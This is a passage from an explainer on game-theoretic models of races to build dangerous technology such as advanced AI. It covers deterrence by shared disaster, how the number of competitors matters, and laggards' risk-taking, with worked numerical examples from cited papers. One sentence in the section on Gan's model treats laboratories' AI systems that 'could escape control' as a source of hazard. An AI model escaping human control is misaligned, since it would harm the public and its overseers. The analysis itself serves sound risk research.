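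Similar products make the race more likely, because two safe products are then more likely to end up competing for the same market. If the safety of one product were unrelated to the safety of the other, both launching would be an equilibrium only above a 90% share, and it would never be the only equilibrium.

Imperfect tests can produce the opposite problem. Suppose each test catches an unsafe product only 80% of the time. If both firms wait, each now expects a profit of 12.4, because both tests may miss the danger. If at least one launches early, their combined profit is 30 instead of 24.8, since a launch reveals what the tests could miss. But with a pioneer's share of 55%, neither firm launches, because each would rather the other launch first. A firm that launches alone expects only 7.5, less than the 12.4 it expects if both wait. If its rival launches, it expects 22.5 from waiting and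 15 from launching too.

A somewhat more exclusive prize would end this delay. If the pioneer kept more than about 65% of the market, launching alone would be worth more than waiting together. Exclusivity can reward a pioneer for information that its rival would otherwise get for free, so it does not always make the firms' joint result worse.

A delay that is too long for the firms may still be right for everyone else. In the illustration with imperfect tests, waiting is better for society once the harm from an unsafe product exceeds about 1.6 times the total benefit per period of a safe one (profits plus customers' gains). More generally, Choi and colleagues show that it is best for neither firm to launch early when the two periods count about equally and the potential harm to society is large enough.

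*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) traces the theory of second-mover advantages through 1980s work on research and development, and credits Hoppe (2000) with showing how uncertainty can turn a race to adopt a technology into a waiting game. As adoption becomes less likely to be profitable, the information that a pioneer reveals to its rivals becomes more important than its head start.

This reason for delay is weaker when the risk is shared. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that has not launched loses nothing if its rival's product proves unsafe, and it survives to learn from the failure. If the pioneer's failure would destroy both firms, the follower could learn only from success. If a launch could not be undone, early experimentation would also lose its main benefit, because a firm that discovered the danger could no longer stop the harm. The free-riding result therefore applies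 much better to defective products and survivable accidents than to the ignition of the atmosphere.

A second-mover advantage can even increase the danger when firms are deciding whether to stop rather than whether to start. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn of each other's stops only after a delay, each would prefer to stop second. The first firm's profits shrink while its rival keeps advancing, and the disaster risk continues until the rival notices and stops too. If firms learn of stops quickly enough, every equilibrium still ends the race, but they may go beyond the limit that would hold if they learned immediately. Under a condition on long-run payoffs, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

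## Does a worse shared disaster deter the race?

A worse disaster deters a competitor only if the competitor's own restraint would make the disaster less likely. Whether restraint has that effect often depends on what the rival does. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about deterrence largely because they assume different things about the rival.

### A two-player example

Suppose two competitors have built the same new technology, but it is not yet safe. Each can deploy it now or wait for a safe version. If one or both deploy now, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each competitor loses D. If there is no disaster, a lone deployer wins a prize worth W, and if both deploy or both wait, each has an even chance of winning it. These numbers are illustrative.

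| One competitor's expected payoff | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0.5W | −0.1D |
| It deploys | 0.9W − 0.1D | 0.45W − 0.1D |

If the rival deploys, the competitor faces the same 10% chance of disaster whether or not it deploys too. The expected loss of 0.1D is the same in both payoffs, so deploying is better by 0.45W even if the disaster is extinction. If the rival waits, there is a danger only if the competitor deploys. Deploying then gains the competitor 0.4W but adds an expected loss of 0.1D, so it is better only when D is below 4W.

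Below 4W, the example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each competitor does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited. Above 4W, it is a trust dilemma, also known as a coordination game or stag hunt. Each competitor wants to wait if the other waits and to deploy if the other deploys, so mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both equilibria.

If each deployment instead has its own independent 10% chance of causing the disaster, two deployments raise the total chance to 19%. A competitor that follows its rival into deployment gains 0.405W but adds 0.09D to its own expected loss. D no longer cancels, and when D exceeds 4.5W, a competitor does best to wait whatever its rival does.

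| Size of the loss D | If a second deployment adds no danger | If a second deployment adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4W | Both deploy | Both deploy |
| Between 4W and 4.5W | Both wait or both deploy | Both wait or both deploy |
| Above 4.5W | Both wait or both deploy | Both wait |

In general, D affects a competitor's decision in proportion to how much its own deployment would change the chance of disaster. If deploying would not change that chance, D has no effect. A larger D is a reason to wait if deploying would add to the danger, but a reason to hurry if the competitor believes it would reduce the danger by displacing a more careless rival.

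### If the rival is certain to deploy

The economist David Tan argues that the disaster term cancels in a real race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, compares the payoffs of two players at the moment when one of them deploys. If the winner takes everything, they are

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys
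- −(1 − π)D for the other player

V is the value of the technology, π is the chance that it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it. A player prefers deploying to being second when πV exceeds I. The expected disaster loss doesn't affect this comparison because both players bear it.

Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if πV also covers the expected disaster loss. The "suicide region" mentioned earlier lies between these two points, where players deploy at an expected loss. The next table shows this region for a 90% chance of safety and a deployment cost of 9. The last column gives the joint optimum, which counts both players' disaster losses.

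| Disaster loss D | A player deploys if V is above | Deploying pays for that player if V is above | Deploying pays for both players together if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 900 | 10 | 110 | 210 |

For example, if V is 50 and D is 900, the player that deploys expects −54, but the other expects −90.

Tan correctly concludes that a larger loss from disaster widens the suicide region, although the proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order. The region widens because deployment becomes unprofitable in more cases, while the point at which players deploy stays at 10. A larger loss therefore neither slows the race nor speeds it up.

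In Tan's model, a larger disaster loss speeds up the race when each player believes its own technology is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player believes that its own technology is 90% safe and its rival's is 80% safe. If the disaster loss, D, is 90, deploying first lowers the player's expected loss from 18 to 9. That saving covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the technology were worthless. Both players can hold this belief at once, and the more a player fears the disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy first.

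The weak point in the cancellation argument is Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. The comparison therefore leaves out the case where both players wait. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival accelerates by default.

Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. A country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue if its rival fears retaliation. Waiting then avoids the disaster, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. With the numbers in the table and a D of 900, the value of striking would have to exceed 110 instead of 10.

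Even a short delay can make D affect the decision again. In Tan's model, safety improves with time spent on research. Suppose V is 15, D is 900, and a player that waits would delay the first deployment just long enough to raise the chance of safety from 90% to 91%. Its expected payoff would be −81 if it waited and −85.5 if it deployed immediately, so it would wait, although it expects to lose the prize. If the rival were going to deploy immediately, waiting would not delay the first deployment, so the expected payoff from waiting would be −90 and the player would deploy.

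### If the rival might wait

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) wrote *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* for RAND, an American policy research organization. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected disaster cost c.

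A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, normal development by both countries is an equilibrium. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries then accelerate if c is 10, but normal development by both is an equilibrium if c is 20.

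Restraint can be stable without being guaranteed. If the rival accelerates, a country bears the same disaster cost c whether or not it accelerates too, so c cancels, as it does in Tan's model. Accelerating is then always the best response, and mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Tan on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, but they disagree about whether to assume such a rival.

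Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if a second accelerating country increased the danger. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to each country's expected cost, the best response to an accelerating rival would be normal development. With c at 20, mutual restraint would then be the only equilibrium.

They also consider a race that takes many rounds, with the same chance in each that a success ends it. Until then, the countries earn something from partial progress, and each keeps to one speed throughout. Suppose c is 10, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 at the end. If the race has a 50% chance of ending in each round, restraint lasts only if, in each round before the last, it earns a country at least 6 more than accelerating would. If the chance is 10%, the required advantage is only about 0.67, because the country can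 expect to collect it over more rounds. Restraint can therefore last when the prize is distant, even if the disaster cost alone would not sustain it.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, the assumptions that would lead a state to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. In the two-player example, this would mean that D is well above 4W.

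That conclusion depends on how bad the competitors think losing would be. D is how much worse a disaster is than a safe defeat. In the example, a state that thinks defeat would be just as bad as the disaster has a D of zero, even if the disaster would kill everyone. Enmity equals 1 in this case, and the state is in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a trust dilemma, each competitor must judge how likely its rival is to wait. The size of the disaster matters here, although it cancels against a rival that is certain to deploy. In the first version of the two-player example, waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival waits is at least

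0.45W / (0.05W + 0.1D)

When D is 6W, a competitor must be at least 69% confident that its rival will wait. The required confidence falls to 22% when D is 20W and to 4.5% when D is 100W. A worse disaster therefore lowers the trust that restraint requires, but no finite loss lowers it to zero.

This also qualifies Tan's prediction about warning shots, which are limited accidents that show people how bad a disaster could be. Tan expects them to have little effect unless they lead to new rules or change the prize. But if an accident raised both competitors' estimate of D from 2W to 6W, mutual waiting would become an equilibrium. They might still race, because each would need to be quite confident that the other would wait.

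### If competitors can pause and resume

The competitors in these examples cannot see and respond to each other's moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster always costs both firms all their future profits, so a worse danger in this model means a more likely disaster.

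Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. The firms are in danger only when their technology is ahead of the safety threshold, the level that safety knowledge has reached, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both profits grow when the firms advance together.

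To illustrate, let α be 20%, β be 10% and g be 0.5. Firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace exactly at the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth, and pacing is better for both firms if the hazard exceeds

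(1 − g)(α − β) = 5% a year

A second cutoff applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. By pacing, the leader gives up half the growth from its own progress, or ten percentage points a year. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the hazard exceeds

(1 − g)α = 10% a year

Fudenberg and Koh show that these cutoffs separate three cases.

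| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Always racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between 5% and 10% a year | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

A high hazard can rule out constant racing because it gives a leader a reason to slow down even if its rival will not. Only the most advanced technology creates danger, so a leader can remove the danger for a while by slowing down. A firm level with a rival that never slows down cannot reduce the hazard by pausing, so the hazard does not affect its choice, as in Tan's model.

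In the middle case, that reason is not strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader starts at the threshold with a small lead. If it slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, it receives 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would give it 0.3448, about 1.5% more. The leader gains from slowing down only if the rival also slows down after catching up.

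Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the illustration, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%. A higher profit from a firm's own progress raises both cutoffs and so favors racing. Greater harm from a rival's progress lowers the first cutoff, because mutual racing becomes less profitable. If β rises from 10% to 15%, the first cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5%, while the second stays at 10%.

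In the low-hazard case, with a hazard of 3% a year, racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.03) = 12.5 times a firm's current annual profit, while pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times. Both firms prefer to race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when it pays each firm at least as much as mutual racing. When the hazard is below the second cutoff, the firms can enforce it by threatening to race forever if either one starts racing.

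A hazard of 3% a year gives a 59% chance of disaster within 30 years. The firms still prefer to race because they discount distant profits heavily and count only their own losses. If they also counted some of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start, because firms already above the threshold must pause and remain exposed to the hazard until safety knowledge catches up. In the illustration, tied firms are willing to wait longer when the technology is more dangerous. They prefer pausing to racing if the wait is no longer than about 1.7 years at a hazard of 7%, or 3.9 years at a hazard of 12%.

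Firms can cooperate and still take risks. In the middle case, if the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the danger is still limited in every equilibrium when firms discount at a rate above α and safety progresses faster than half the maximum development speed. A firm can always pause and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, which guarantees it a minimum payoff that outcomes with too much risk could not provide.

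These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress at once, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

### If competitors stop for good

In the model of *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always ends up between two levels of technology. The lower level is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper level is where two tied firms would each stop if they believed the other was about to.

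A greater hazard can lower both levels but never raise them. In the earlier example of two firms dividing a constant flow of profit, with k at 0.1, the firms stopped between about levels 4 and 5, with a chance of disaster between 8% and 12%. If the hazard is twice as great at every level, rising by two percentage points with each unit of technology instead of one, they stop between about levels 2.2 and 2.5, and the chance of disaster falls to between 5% and 6%.

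Beyond the upper level, each firm wants to stop only if its rival will stop too, which is a trust dilemma. A firm can solve it by stopping visibly and permanently, because its rival will then follow. Fudenberg and Koh also show that either the firms stop together at the upper level, or one stops earlier and the other continues alone to a point below that level.

This solution requires each firm to believe that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that might face a rival that will never stop. The example here uses the same values of α, β and the discount rate as before, with a constant hazard of 25% a year that ends when both firms stop. If a firm stops first and its rival follows at once, its future profits are worth 6.7 times its current annual profit. If the rival never stops, they are worth only twice its current annual profit. If the firm races forever, they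 are worth 3.3 times its current annual profit. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 29% chance that the rival is rational.

If the hazard is 50% a year, a 9% chance is enough. Below the required level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Above it, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability has an upper limit. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, that limit is 16% with the lower hazard and 1% with the higher one. As in the two-player example, firms need less trust to show restraint when the danger is greater.

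The effect reverses if stopping does not end the danger. Suppose a technology remains hazardous as long as it exists, and one more unit would raise a firm's profit by 5% but permanently raise the annual risk of disaster by one percentage point. The firm discounts the future at 5% a year. If the existing risk is 2% a year, the extra danger costs the firm about 0.01/(0.05 + 0.02), or 14% of the value of its future profits. This exceeds the 5% gain, so the firm stops. If the existing risk is 20% a year, the cost is about 0.01/(0.05 + 0.20), or 4%, which is less than the gain, so the firm continues.

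A firm that already expects a short future has little to protect, so a high background risk prolongs the race. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose". The firm is restrained by how much each step raises the hazard, so a severe hazard that no longer grows cannot stop it. In the model with a safety threshold, by contrast, the danger also continues during a pause, but a long enough pause ends it. The firms therefore still have a future worth protecting, and a greater hazard gives them a reason to wait.

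## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

More competitors make a race more dangerous in most models, but in Polborn's model the danger falls as the number grows beyond two. The table gives the main results. The percentages are chances of disaster under chosen inputs, so readers can compare them within a row but not between rows.

| Model | Effect of more competitors on the danger | Illustration |
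|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows any team's capability | Rises | 0% with two teams, 60% with five |
| Armstrong and colleagues, everyone knows every team's capability | Rises | 42% with two teams, 67% with five |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability | Rises in dangerous races, can fall in safer ones | 56% with two teams and 72% with five, or 3.0% and 1.3% |
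| Polborn | Falls beyond two | 21% with two players, 15% with five, 9% with ten |
| Gan | Rises | 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, 81% with four or five |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rises | Firms move part of a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed |

The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whose choice causes the disaster, how much one step changes the odds of winning, and what a new competitor adds to the race. The results are more consistent about the effect of the first rival than about the effect of later ones. A lone developer takes no risk in Polborn's example, and in Gan's scenario it would choose the same pace as the common rule, with a 6% chance of disaster.

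### Only the winner's precautions count

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters. With n teams, a small cut d in one team's safety therefore causes an expected loss of d/n, which is 0.5d with two teams and 0.2d with five.

The gain from the cut doesn't shrink in the same way. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be near the front, but a team near the front is more likely to have someone just ahead whom it can overtake. When nobody knows any team's capability, these two effects cancel exactly, so each team has the same temptation as before and less to deter it. If enmity e is 0.5 and m, the importance of capability compared with caution, is 1, each team chooses full safety when there are two teams but a safety level of only 0.4 when there are five, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

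The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to all three states of knowledge, again with e at 0.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams, m = 1 | Five teams, m = 1 | Two teams, m = 5 | Five teams, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it takes more risk when the second team is close behind. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

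When each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals has two opposing effects. Teams with low capability take risks, and the cutoff rises with the number of rivals. In the example, a team takes some risk if its capability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. But the most capable team still wins, and that team is less likely to have low capability in a race of five than in a race of two.

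When m is 1, every team is weak enough to take risks, so adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When m is 5, the chance that the winner is weak enough to take any risk is 9% with two teams and 8% with five. If the winner takes a risk, the average chance of disaster is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

In this example, five teams are safer than two only when m is above about 3.8. At that point the chance of disaster is already about 5%, so extra teams help only in races that are fairly safe without them. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember each other's capabilities.

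### Why two can be the worst number

Polborn assumes that the least safe technology determines the danger, whoever wins. When p is 0.5, each player loses 1.25 in a disaster if there are two players and 1.05 if there are ten, including the lost chance of the prize. The loss that deters each player therefore changes little as more competitors join.

In a race that could kill everyone, each player stands to lose its own life, however many others would die. Ordinary pollution is different because each polluter in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage and so pollutes more.

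The benefit of a small step falls much faster, because the step is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. The next table continues the earlier example, with a prize worth half the disaster loss, decisiveness of 4 and a threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10.

| Players | Gain in the chance of winning from loosening by 1% | Chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium |
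|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 percentage points | 21% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 9% |

The last two chances of disaster are higher than the 14% for five players and 5% for ten that the earlier condition gives, because that condition rules out gains only from small steps. Suppose ten players have all chosen 1.46, where the chance of disaster is 5%. One player could jump to 2.5 and raise its chance of winning, if there is no disaster, from 10% to 49%. The chance of disaster would rise to 17%, but the player's expected payoff would still improve from about −0.004 to 0.036. So even when no player in a large group can gain from a small step, one may still gain from a large one. Polborn's proof that two is the worst number of players relies on the small-step condition. Two is still the worst number in this example when large jumps are allowed, but adding players then reduces the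 chance of disaster by less.

The result also requires that no player values the prize at more than the disaster loss. Polborn considers this a mild assumption, since almost nobody would accept a 50% chance of death for any prize. The assumption is less plausible for a smaller disaster, such as a ban on the technology. If the prize were worth three times the disaster loss, the chance of disaster would be 49% with two players and 52% with three, because each of the three would expect less from the contest and so have less to lose from a disaster.

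A more serious limitation is that Polborn holds the highest valuation of the prize fixed while adding players. The player who values the prize most determines the safest equilibrium, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who values it very highly. If a third player joins the original two and values the prize at the full disaster loss, rather than at half of it as they do, the chance of disaster rises from 21% to 33%. A third player like the first two would have lowered it to 20%.

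### Does a newcomer bring its own hazard?

In Gan's model, every laboratory's research adds to the danger, and each new laboratory brings its own compute. In the main version, however, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so three laboratories each produce a third of it and five each produce a fifth. This assumption isolates how the number of laboratories affects incentives. Gan does not present it as an estimate of how much danger a new laboratory would add.

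With more laboratories, each one's caution removes a smaller part of the total hazard. The benefit of a head start also falls, but more slowly. The reduction in hazard that would justify another month of delay (the hurdle) therefore rises with every laboratory added. The last column shows the hurdle under another assumption Gan considers, that each laboratory carries a fixed hazard of its own.

| Laboratories | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of disaster | Hurdle if each laboratory's hazard is fixed (% a month) |
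|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5 |

The chance of disaster stops rising once there are four laboratories, but only because the model reserves 5% of compute for safety, which limits research to 95%. The incentive to go faster keeps growing as more laboratories join.

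If each laboratory's hazard is fixed, its own caution prevents the same amount of danger however many rivals it has. The hurdle then peaks at three laboratories, and five would each choose the same pace as two. As in Polborn's model, a small lead changes the odds of winning less when there are more rivals. A slower pace for each laboratory still does not make the industry safer, because five laboratories at that pace produce two and a half times as much hazard as two. Gan's figures imply a chance of disaster of about 40% to 60% with two laboratories and about 72% to 90% with five. For the chosen inputs, Gan finds that total risk rises with each laboratory added, from one to five, but this is not a general theorem.

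Fixed hazards seem more natural to assume when each laboratory builds its own systems and any of those systems could escape control. The first version fits better if the danger depends on the industry's total activity and new laboratories only split that activity among more owners.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A new competitor may also draw on the same engineers, chips and money as existing ones. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays success. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms increases the total devoted to speed and makes a disaster more likely if one firm succeeds.

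In a simpler model that illustrates the mechanism, N firms split a fixed pool of resources equally. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the winner's chance of causing a disaster is the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if another firm wins safely, and −1 if there is a disaster. In equilibrium, each firm spends (N − 1)/(3N − 1) of its resources on speed.

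| Firms | Part of the pool spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

As the number of firms grows, each additional unit of speed adds less to a firm's chance of winning. The firm's incentive to invest in safety falls even faster, because its own safety matters only if it wins, so it shifts resources from safety to speed. Each firm also has a smaller chance of winning the prize and faces a greater risk of disaster. With more than three firms, the race has a negative expected value for every firm.

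A firm would not gain by quitting. If one of five firms left and the other four divided the pool, the chance of disaster would be 27%, and the expected payoff of the firm that left would be −0.27 instead of −0.14. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, reports a similar explanation from Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the original model. A firm outside the market would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well compete for the prize.

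In the original model, the effect of giving each firm more resources depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring the expected date of success forward. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of these resources on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical market size, above which the race has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as to go faster. Even in this one model, then, the danger depends on each firm's resources as well as the number of competitors.

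### More actors, more mistakes

Even without a prize, extra actors can raise the risk through errors of judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each person acts on their own estimate of whether the action would do good, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

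Suppose that a project is too dangerous, and that each actor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one actor, 19% with two, 41% with five and 65% with ten. A prize makes this worse, because an actor that gains from being first needs less reassurance about safety. If a prize doubled each actor's chance of going ahead to 20%, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead would rise from 41% to 67%.

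Experts do make mistakes of this kind. Polborn recounts that an early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the calculated energy, because its designers had treated one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel as almost inert.

Such errors also weaken the case for having many rivals in Polborn's model, where all players share beliefs about the threshold. If their estimates differed, the most optimistic player might choose a much looser technology than the rest. The others would then want to match it even if they thought it reckless.

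The size of the curse depends on how independent the actors' mistakes are. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would all be wrong together, and the chance that someone went ahead would stay at 10%. The curse also depends on whether each actor can act alone. If five actors with independent errors had to decide by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance that they went ahead would fall to about 0.9%.

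## How do gaps between rivals, and knowledge of those gaps, change the risk?

A competitor that is behind needs luck to win. Suppose that a laggard is one unit behind and that the final gap between the rivals follows a normal distribution centered on that figure. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the laggard wins 2.3% of the time. If it switches to a riskier method that raises the standard deviation to 2, it wins 31% of the time, although its average result is no better. The leader wants less variation, since the same change cuts its own chance of winning from 98% to 69%.

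In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) studied a long contest in which players control only how variable the results are. They found that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

Evenly matched competitors may also take big risks. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let the workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournament choose their risk as well as their effort, and found that they took too much risk and made little effort. Lazear and Rosen's formula suggests why. In the earlier example, prizes of 100 and 0 produced an effort of 5. If the workers make their results twice as variable, extra effort is half as likely to change the winner, so effort falls to 2.5. Each worker still wins half the time but works less. Hvide found that giving the top prize to the most moderate result, instead of the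 highest, can lower risk and raise effort.

In a model of election campaigns by Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2009), even the stronger candidate may choose a risky program because it discourages the opponent or keeps both sides from spending heavily.

### When a laggard gives up

A competitor that falls behind may reduce its effort or quit because it no longer expects to win. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers built patent-race models with this discouragement effect in the 1980s. In some models of this kind, even a slight lead makes the rival drop out at once.

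The option to gamble delays that point. The next table extends the opening example to other gaps, with a prize worth 100.

| Units behind | Chance of winning with the steady method | Chance of winning with the risky method | Value of switching to the risky method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 40% | 24 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 31% | 29 |
| 3 | almost 0% | 6.7% | 7 |
| 5 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

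If staying in the race costs 5, a follower with only the steady method quits once it is more than 0.8 units behind. With the risky method, it stays until it is 3.3 units behind. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) finds the same pattern in a race over time, where a follower that is not too far behind stays in and hopes for a lucky breakthrough. If the risky move has a predictable result, a small lead again drives the follower out.

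The last column also shows how much shared danger a laggard would accept. A laggard is most dangerous when it can win only with luck. If the risky method could cause a disaster, a laggard one unit behind would still use it unless its own expected loss exceeded 29. At five units behind, an expected loss of 0.6 would be enough to stop it.

### A gap can be safer or more dangerous than a tie

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled a race between two states in which a gamble by the one behind endangers both. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without danger.

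Before that, a state can wait or deploy what it has. At level 2 it can deploy a powerful version that it understands poorly or a basic version that it understands well. At level 1 it can build only the basic version, which it understands poorly. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. Enmity has the same meaning as before, and Stafford and colleagues assume it is below 1, so disaster is worse than defeat.

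Suppose an attempt with the basic version ends the race half the time, either by winning or by causing a disaster. The chance of disaster is 5% if the state understands the version well and 30% if it doesn't. A laggard at level 1 can compare the two ways the race might end.

- If the leader uses the basic version, there is a 5% chance of disaster and a 45% chance that the leader wins. The laggard's expected loss is 0.05 + 0.45e.
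- If the laggard uses it, there is a 30% chance of disaster and a 20% chance that the laggard wins. Its expected loss is 0.30.

If we ignore the small chance of catching up, the laggard deploys when e is above about 0.56. The table shows the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium, assuming that the powerful version ends the race in 80% of attempts and that a state has a 5% chance of moving up a level each round.

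| Enmity | Chance that one attempt with the basic version ends the race | Chance of disaster with a leader and a laggard | Chance of disaster if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 9.7% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 11.6% | 11.9% |

In the first row, the laggard waits and only the leader deploys. A tie is slightly more dangerous because both states try to deploy, which leaves less time for either to master the technology. In the second row, slightly higher enmity makes the laggard deploy. The leader then switches to its powerful version to finish first, and the chance of disaster quadruples. If the laggard caught up, it could use the basic version with much less risk, and both states would be more careful. In the third row, the basic version is too weak to justify the risk, so the laggard waits again.

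Stafford and colleagues prove that, for a range of inputs, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, and that a tie is at least as dangerous otherwise. They also find that higher enmity never makes the race safer.

### Safer technology can provoke riskier use

In the same model, making the poorly understood version safer can increase the total danger, because states become more willing to use it. Economists call this risk compensation. The next table uses the inputs from one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which enmity is 0.3 and the race starts with a leader and a laggard.

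| Chance of disaster per attempt with a poorly understood version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the basic version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the basic version and the laggard waits, but both use the powerful version if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can build | 17% |
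| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can build | 6% |

Cutting the danger of each attempt from 22% to 16% quadruples the total danger of the race. Once the states always deploy their most powerful version, making each attempt safer does reduce the total danger, but even when the danger of each attempt is 6%, the total is still higher than it was at 22%.

Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful, since bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case any improvement helps. In milder rivalries, researchers might do more good by improving the less powerful version of the technology, or by waiting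 to share results until they have removed most of the danger.

These results describe the safest equilibrium, and states may fail to reach it. The model also treats the speed of learning as fixed, so a state can't respond to a gap by investing more in research.

### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* always know who is ahead. In the simpler model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge itself adds to the danger. An example is a race between two teams with e = 1 and m = 2, where m measures how much capability matters compared with caution.

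| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

As shown earlier, two teams that know nothing about capability choose full safety when m is 2.

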